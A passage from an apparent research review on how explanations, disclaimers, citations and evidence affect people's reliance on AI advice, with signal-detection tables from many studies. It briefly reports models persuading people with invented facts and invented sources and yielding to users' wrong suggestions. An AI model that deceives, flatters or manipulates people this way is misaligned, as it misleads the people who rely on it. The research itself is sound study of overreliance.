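Fok and Weld proposed in 2023 that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, a reader can easily verify a route drawn through a maze by following it and checking whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors behind a prediction of someone's income describes how the system reached its answer but gives the reader no similar way to check it.

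This argument fits the law-test results well, because the passage in each question contains everything a reader needs to check each claim in the explanation. It also fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, where most of the explanations contained facts that readers could not check on their own, but the links gave them sources to consult.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The explanations discussed the car's condition and specifications, but a buyer could not use them to confirm what the car was worth. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often, 37.7% of the time compared with 40.0% without explanations, but this difference was not significant (p = .515). On these figures, d′, which measures how well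 people distinguished right advice from wrong, rose only from 0.27 to 0.35. With 3,840 judgements, the interval for the change runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so a large improvement is unlikely.

The same experiment tested a different kind of transparency by showing some people two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Acceptance rose by about five points for right advice and six for wrong advice, leaving d′ almost unchanged. The researchers draw on Fok and Weld to explain both results, arguing that participants learned more about the system's reasoning but got no new evidence about the car. This account also fits Marusich and colleagues' findings on predictions about students and incomes, where explanations raised reliance but not accuracy.

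The results on the picture puzzles are harder to explain, because readers can check the text against the picture. If it says that the number of triangles rises by one in each row, they can count the triangles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes takes too much mental effort, which would mean that an explanation has to make checking easy, not just possible.

That is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test. If researchers decide how easy an answer was to verify only after seeing whether the explanation helped, no result can count against the theory. They could measure ease of verification beforehand by timing how long pilot participants take to find a known error with and without the explanation.

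Whether an explanation helps also depends on more than the task. In the law-test experiment, readers' accuracy was 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanations but only 55.5% with experts' explanations of the same questions. One likely reason is that the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to describe how each of the four options related to the argument. Even when it chose the wrong option, its explanation discussed the right one, so readers could compare them. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude only for the logic behind its best choice.

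The two experiments therefore differed in model and explanation format as well as task. To separate these effects, researchers could use one model for both tasks and vary whether its explanation covers every option or only the chosen one.

### Arguments for both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested whether reading arguments for and against a claim helps people judge whether it is true. They split 80 people into five groups and asked each person to judge 20 claims. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. One group had no help. Each of the other four saw a different aid: a one-sided explanation by GPT-3.5, arguments by GPT-3.5 for and against the claim, ten passages from Wikipedia, or the passages with a one-sided explanation.

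GPT-3.5's one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people's judgements matched those verdicts. Three of the groups never saw the verdicts, so their figures only measure how often they reached the same conclusion as the explanations.

| Help | Match when the verdict was right | Match when the verdict was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
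| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Si and colleagues conclude that arguments for both sides reduce overreliance. The arguments cut agreement with GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%, but they also cut agreement with its right verdicts from 87% to 73%. People became more sceptical overall, but their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by d′, barely changed. Since GPT-3.5 was usually right, people would lose about 11 right judgements per 100 claims and gain fewer than five.

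Palod and colleagues found a slightly higher d′ for two-sided explanations than for one-sided ones, but with only 16 people per group, their comparison was too small to settle which is higher. The true difference could be as large as 0.5 in either direction.

No group in this study saw the AI's verdict without an explanation. The rise in d′ from 0.25 to 0.74 with one-sided explanations could therefore come partly or entirely from the verdict itself, since GPT-3.5 was more accurate on these topics than the participants were.

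Some arguments for the wrong side were easy to dismiss. For example, the argument against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that it has 14. Other arguments gave readers who didn't already know the subject no way to tell which side was right. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, the argument in favour just repeated the claim, and the argument against was that he ranks fifth, which is correct.

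People's comments suggest that they often relied on accidental clues in the explanations. When they judged a claim correctly despite a wrong one-sided explanation, their most common comment (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. In 26.9% of their comments on the two-sided arguments, people noted that both sides had reached the same conclusion. Newer models may produce more coherent arguments for false claims, leaving fewer of these clues.

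The Wikipedia passages produced a somewhat higher d′ than either kind of explanation alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. People spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with a one-sided explanation, but their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% and 74% respectively.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Bo and colleagues tried three changes to advice from GPT-4o. The first added a reminder to verify the information. The second highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave the argument for an answer but left out the answer itself, so readers had to work it out. The table gives the results for law-test questions, counting only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the model's.

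| Advice | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each mainly made people more cautious. Only the disclaimer was associated with people accepting more right advice and less wrong advice. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. It might have reminded people to use checks they already had, such as rereading the question.

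The evidence for this is weak. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing H by F, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). But the ratio also rises when people simply become more cautious. It is 1.1 when H is 95% and F is 87%, and 1.5 when H is 60% and F is 40%, although d′ is about 0.5 in both cases. Of the 12 comparisons of this ratio, only the disclaimer's was significant, and it came from just two law-test questions.

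The disclaimer did not have this effect when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. If moving more than halfway towards the model's estimate counts as accepting it, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of helpful advice from 80% to 74% and of unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%, so d′ stayed at about 0.57. A reminder to verify could hardly help, because people could not count the beans hidden inside the jar.

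In everyday use, people might also stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that such disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users.

Highlighting marks uncertainty about words rather than facts. A word may be marked as uncertain only because the model could have phrased the same fact another way, and a false statement may not be marked because the model gave every word a high probability. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had calculated it. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice without highlighting.

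On the law-test questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice (p = .02). Their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they had relied on the model appropriately.

### Explaining uncertainty and showing the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of why a model is uncertain. Their method finds passages in the evidence that agree or conflict with a claim, then has a language model describe how each one affects its certainty. Ordinary explanations instead justify the verdict.

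The 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. All participants saw the AI's confidence as a percentage and could open the two documents on which it had based its verdict.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
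| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| For the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, and there was no sign that either affected the use of right and wrong verdicts differently. Acceptance mostly rose slightly when people saw an argument for the verdict and fell slightly when they saw reasons to doubt it.

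Some uncertainty explanations were confusing. One concerned the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build it. The evidence included the headline of an article denying that a professor had said this. The explanation presented the headline as contradicting the claim, but also presented a few words from the same headline as supporting it. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory".

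Warren and colleagues credit the evidence documents with helping people evaluate the AI regardless of which explanation they saw. The documents may have helped, but every group had them, so the experiment could not measure how much. Participants also saw the AI's certainty and used its verdicts more often when certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%). Adding a group without documents would show how much of the d′ of about 1 came from the evidence.

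In the newer study, 83% of participants who saw no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Explanations therefore replaced some of the reading without a detectable loss of discrimination. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people clicked on links only about a quarter of the time. The newer study's documents opened on the same page, and participants were told to treat them as reasonably reliable.

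Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built citations that point to steps in a calculation instead of web pages. For example, if a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchase between the cart and the checkout, a manager can hold the cursor over that number to see how it was calculated. She would see that the system looked only at mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3% added something to their cart and 36% reached the checkout, and could do the subtraction herself.

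Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing these citations with program code and with no explanation. In the first, every claim was right, and people rated claims with citations more accurate than claims with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation. Code contains the same calculation, but only people who can read code can use it to find a mistake.

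The first experiment alone could not show that people had become better at telling right claims from wrong ones, because anything that made them more trusting would also have raised their ratings of right claims. The lower ratings of wrong claims in the second experiment are more encouraging, but the two experiments used different versions of the chatbot. Participants also rated accuracy instead of deciding whether to act on a claim. A direct test would mix right and wrong claims in one experiment and record which ones people accept.

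### Results by task

The table compares the main results. Arrows show the change from showing the answer or advice alone, unless the first column names another comparison. The column on checking is a judgement of what readers could check in each task with the materials they had, since none of these studies measured it.

| Task and change tested | Could readers check the answer? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdict |
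|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Rarely | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | Raised acceptance; no clear gain in discrimination |
| Factual questions: sources (Kim and colleagues) | Yes, by opening links | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | Improved discrimination |
| Picture puzzles: explanation after the answer (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes, with effort | 65% → 62% | Not reported; recovery stayed at 34% | Raised confidence only |
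| Law-test questions: explanation (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes, against the passage | 63% → 89% | Not reported; recovery rose from 28% to 48% | Probably improved discrimination |
| Used-car prices: explanation (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | Hardly | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% | Raised acceptance; no clear gain in discrimination |
| True-or-false claims: two-sided instead of one-sided text (Si and colleagues) | Only when the text gave itself away | 87% → 73% | 65% → 44% | Lowered acceptance only |
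| Law-test questions: disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Yes, against the passage | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | Possible gain in discrimination, from two questions |
| Beans in a jar: disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | No | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | Lowered acceptance only |
| Fact-checking: uncertainty explanation instead of none (Warren and colleagues) | Yes, in the documents | 73% → 71% | 36% → 32% | No detectable change |
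| Claims about data: citations instead of none (Law and colleagues) | Yes, step by step | Not measured; accuracy ratings rose | Not measured; accuracy ratings fell | Promising, but needs a test of acceptance |

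## Measuring reliance in long answers, conversations and everyday use

The methods described so far need one AI answer, one decision about it and a known correct answer. Someone who spends an afternoon writing a report with a chatbot may provide none of these. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the problem to three features of language models. People use them interactively, so reliance can build up over many messages with no single point at which the user accepts an answer. The answers are long texts that can be right in some places and wrong in others. People also use the models for things like career advice, where there may be no agreed right answer.

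Reliance can be hard to score even when a user chooses between only two options. If she accepts a model's argument for option A but picks B for her own reasons, it is unclear whether she relied on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a text people adopt, tracking adoption over a conversation, and looking at what happens afterwards, weeks later if necessary. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but some studies recorded only reliance on wrong outputs and others only overall reliance.

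### Counting the claims a user adopts

Suppose a user reads a chatbot's explanation of Lake Baikal and then writes her own description of the lake. The explanation contains three true claims and two false ones.

| Claim in the explanation | True? | The user's text |
|---|---|---|
| Baikal is in Siberia | Yes | "This Siberian lake..." |
| It is the deepest lake in the world | Yes | "No lake is deeper" |
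| It holds about a fifth of the world's unfrozen fresh surface water | Yes | "Roughly 20% of all unfrozen fresh surface water" |
| The Lena drains it | No, the Angara does | "Its water flows out through the Lena" |
| It has the largest area of any freshwater lake | No, Lake Superior does | Not mentioned |

She adopted all three true claims and one of the two false ones. These rates, 100% and 50%, play the same role as H and F. Two false claims are too few to judge her by, so researchers have to combine many texts. They should also account for correlation between claims from the same text, since a user who pastes in the whole explanation adopts all five at once.

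Like simple agreement, this count includes claims the user may already have known, such as that Baikal is in Siberia. If she writes a draft before seeing the explanation, researchers can count only the claims missing from that draft.

Leaving a claim out is also different from rejecting it. She may have left out the claim about Baikal's area because she doubted it or because she ran out of space. Researchers can record whether she kept, corrected, contradicted or omitted each claim, and ask her about the omissions afterwards. One study listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* similarly recorded whether users copied, added to, edited or corrected an assistant's text.

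Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, counted only the false claims that participants adopted. They gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors. One task, summarising a scientific article, had 11 planted errors, and another, planning a trip to Copenhagen, had 20. Each participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors left in their text.

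Someone who ignored the chatbot would therefore score zero, the same as someone who kept everything except its errors. In the trip task, the chatbot gave false information when participants asked about the relevant topics, so people who asked little could also score well without noticing an error.

The researchers also logged clicks, scrolling and typing. In the trip task, high scorers typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while low scorers did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In a third task, ranking survival equipment, some high scorers hesitated and questioned the chatbot before adopting its answer, so a sceptical follow-up question doesn't prove that a user resisted the error.

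### Paraphrase, copying and endorsement

A search for the chatbot's exact words would miss most of the claims in the Baikal description. Researchers can instead check whether the user's text states each claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for the itineraries, looking for names and for what the text implied. People should check a sample of these judgements by hand without knowing which claims are false. Distinctive errors also help show where a claim came from. If an itinerary repeats an odd, invented ticket price, the traveller almost certainly got it from the chatbot.

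Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two automatic measures, edit distance and semantic similarity. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "The Lena drains the lake" to "The Angara drains the lake" removes the error with five single-letter edits, while rewording it as "Its water flows out through the Lena" takes many more edits and keeps the error. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of meaning, so it handles paraphrase better, but it may still score the original and corrected sentences as nearly identical.

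Neither measure can distinguish endorsement from copying, because a user who checked every claim and one who pasted the answer unread can submit the same text. A user who quotes a sentence to criticize it will also seem to have adopted it. These measures can find passages that probably came from the model, but a person still has to read them to see how the user used them.

Researchers can find out what users believe by asking them to rate each claim. In the second experiment by Law and colleagues, every participant rated six correct claims and four incorrect ones from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Without explanations, the incorrect claims got higher average ratings than the correct ones (1.63 against 1.11). With citations, the average was −2.17 for incorrect claims and 2.79 for correct ones. But the version with citations also marked incorrect claims in red, so participants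 may have trusted the marking without following the calculation.

### Recording a conversation turn by turn

Researchers need to know what a user thinks before she sends her first message. Jones and colleagues recorded participants' answers and confidence before they received any advice and again after each conversation. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Before that conversation, participants' average confidence in their answer was only 21%.

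People this unsure might change their answer if someone simply asked them again. Jones and colleagues therefore set a chance rate for switching:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

The formula for the chance rate assumes that someone with a confidence of 0 would switch answers half the time and someone with a confidence of 1 would never switch. The average chance rate was 40%, but participants adopted the model's answer 79% of the time. Researchers could measure the chance rate directly by having a group answer twice without a conversation.

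GPT-4.5 persuaded people in 76% of cases when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose to 76%. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so an ordinary chatbot might persuade fewer people.

Measuring confidence only at the start and end of a conversation does not show which reply changed someone's mind. Ibrahim and colleagues propose "turn-by-turn influence scores" but give no formula. A simple version is the change in confidence after each reply. Suppose a user is 60% confident that Canberra is further south than Cape Town. Her confidence falls to 35% after the model disagrees, rises to 40% when she asks how sure it is, and drops to 10% when she asks for a source and gets an invented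 one. The changes are −25, +5 and −30 points, so the invented source affected her more than the original answer did. Stopping to rate their confidence could make participants more careful, so a random half should give ratings only at the start and end.

The user's questions also influence what the model says. In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. This made the models less accurate and less able to resist wrong suggestions, with average drops of up to 30%. Models that had at first declined to answer switched to wrong suggestions about as often as to right ones. A user who keeps suggesting the wrong diagnosis may therefore lead the model to agree with it.

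Comparing right and wrong outputs is complicated because well-informed users may ask better questions and get more right answers. A high acceptance rate for right answers could therefore partly reflect what those users already knew. Researchers should also record whether the user or the model introduced each claim, because when the model repeats a user's own suggestion, she has not adopted it from the model.

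One solution is to assign the model a position in advance, as Jones and colleagues did, but then it cannot change its position during the conversation as an ordinary chatbot can. Another is to show each transcript to a second person, who answers the same question after reading the conversation but did not steer it. Taking part may have a large effect, since Jones and colleagues found conversations much more persuasive than one-line hints that only stated an answer.

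### Usage logs from working systems

Once a system is in everyday use, researchers can study its logs, plant errors in it, or follow people up later.

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people accept, edit or ignore in their normal work | Nothing about accuracy unless someone labels the outputs |
| Planted errors | Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs | Errors may be untypical, and people may act on them |
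| Delayed follow-up | Whether people acted on advice and how things turned out | Many people drop out, and outcomes have other causes |

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found that 59.4% of the code written by AI agents survived into the versions that users saved. The figure was 65.0% for "vibe coding", in which users leave the writing to the agent. The higher rate could mean that vibe coders received better code or that they checked it less carefully.

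A simple example shows why. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are right and users accept 60% of all outputs. Any of these groups could have produced that log:

| Users | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot most errors | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Ignore accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prefer wrong outputs | 55% | 80% | 60% |

Survival is also an imperfect measure of acceptance, because the agent itself rewrites some of its code and bad code can survive when nobody looks at it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) adds that results may depend on whether researchers include code copied from other projects and on how they identify who made a later change.

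*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had both a comparison group and independent ratings. The study covered 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes and raised a red alert for serious problems. Some clinicians saw the alerts, and for the others, the researchers could work out which alerts the tool would have raised.

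After the clinics improved the tool and encouraged staff to use it, about 20% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert when clinicians saw the alerts, compared with 40% when they did not. Clinicians were evidently acting on the alerts, but this difference alone does not show that they were right to act on them.

Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of the visits they rated that ended with a red alert about diagnosis, against 20.5% of those that ended with a green light. The alerts therefore contained useful information, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert. The physicians also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.23 for diagnosis. Clinicians who saw alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, so the tool helped on balance.

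Measuring whether clinicians' reliance tracked accuracy would require an accuracy label for each alert and a record of what the clinician did about it. In a later trial at Penda's clinics, experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious alerts safe and appropriate, according to the medical information service epocrates. That leaves fewer than 100 poor alerts. If clinicians followed about half of those, the estimate of the share they followed would have a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points.

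AI summaries in search engines can influence people who never chose to consult them. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions correctly less often when the AI overview above the search results contained a wrong answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that some participants did not realise they had seen an AI summary, so a survey asking people whether they had relied on AI would miss them.

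### Planted errors in a university course

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment during a data science class. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them four sound suggestions and four deliberately flawed ones. The flaws were a misapplied or invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference and an unsuitable structure. The main comparison involved 129 students, about half of whom had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion.

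| Group | Sound suggestions accepted (H) | Flawed suggestions accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Written reason required | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

Having to give reasons made students much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. Its effect on acceptance differed significantly between sound and flawed suggestions (p < .001), even when the analysis allowed students to vary in how well they told them apart. But many of the reasons were superficial, such as "worth adding", so the students may have benefited mostly from slowing down. The study also included only one flaw of each type, so the result may not extend to other kinds of error.

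Planting errors gives researchers a label for every output, but it means giving people bad advice on purpose. Jones and colleagues mentioned deception in their consent form and gave participants the correct answers at the end. The students in the class discussed the AI feedback afterwards, and the university's ethics board approved the use of their anonymous data after the course ended. Approval at that stage can protect students' privacy but can't give them a choice about receiving flawed advice.

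A detailed warning about planted errors would make people more suspicious than usual. A general warning, like the consent form used by Jones and colleagues, is a reasonable compromise when the errors are harmless. But it does not help a patient or customer who never agreed to take part, and a debriefing comes too late for someone who has already acted on the advice. Planting a wrong dosage in a working clinic would be indefensible. Researchers in clinics can instead label the errors the tool already makes, or test clinicians on questions that affect no patient.

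### Physicians and cited sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

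The table covers cases in which either the physician or the model was right at first and the other was wrong.

| Physician's view of the sources | Right advice adopted (H) | Wrong advice adopted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 64.3% | 35.4% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| At least one supported the answer | 76.9% | 65.2% | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None supported the answer | 34.0% | 8.0% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

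Physicians who saw support in the sources were much more willing to adopt the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The difference in d′ is less certain, because there were only 48 cases in which the model gave wrong advice to a physician who had been right. The table also doesn't prove that the sources caused the shift. Physicians judged the sources after seeing the answer, and those who already found it convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

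It still made sense for physicians to consider the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought the sources supported the model's answer, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But physicians who relied on apparent support gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the sources seemed to support a wrong one.

### When there is no agreed right answer

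Nobody can label advice about leaving a job or ending a friendship as simply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome instead. By their definition, people rely appropriately if they use the model and achieve what they wanted, and overrely if they use it and don't. They underrely if they fail without the model when they could have succeeded only by relying on it.

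These definitions require following people over time. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but their long-term well-being was no better than that of people who had casual conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 US adults, some of whom had 12 advice sessions over three weeks, and recorded what they did as a result. Such studies can show whether advice helps people on average, but not which individuals were right to follow it.

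The main objection is that good outcomes can follow from unjustified reliance. Suppose a chatbot invents a story about a company's growth, and a user takes a job there because of it. If the company happens to thrive, her reliance counts as appropriate under the definition. Conversely, someone who follows sound medical advice and has a rare bad reaction counts as overrelying.

The Penda trial shows how judging reliance by outcomes alone could mislead. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports better decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to epocrates. Because most patients did well anyway, nearly every case where clinicians followed the tool's advice would count as appropriate reliance, including any where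 the advice was bad.

The definitions also make underreliance depend on what would have happened with the model's help, but they don't make overreliance depend on what would have happened without it. If a doctor used the model and the patient died, the case would count as overreliance even if no treatment could have saved her. Giving the model to a random half of users shows how it affects the group, but not what would have happened to any one person.

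People who disagree about the right answer may still agree that some reasons are bad. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. Researchers could give the same advice with good reasons to some people and bad reasons to others, then use the first group's acceptance rate as H and the second group's as F. This would measure whether reliance tracks the quality of the reasons, if independent raters agree on which reasons are good.
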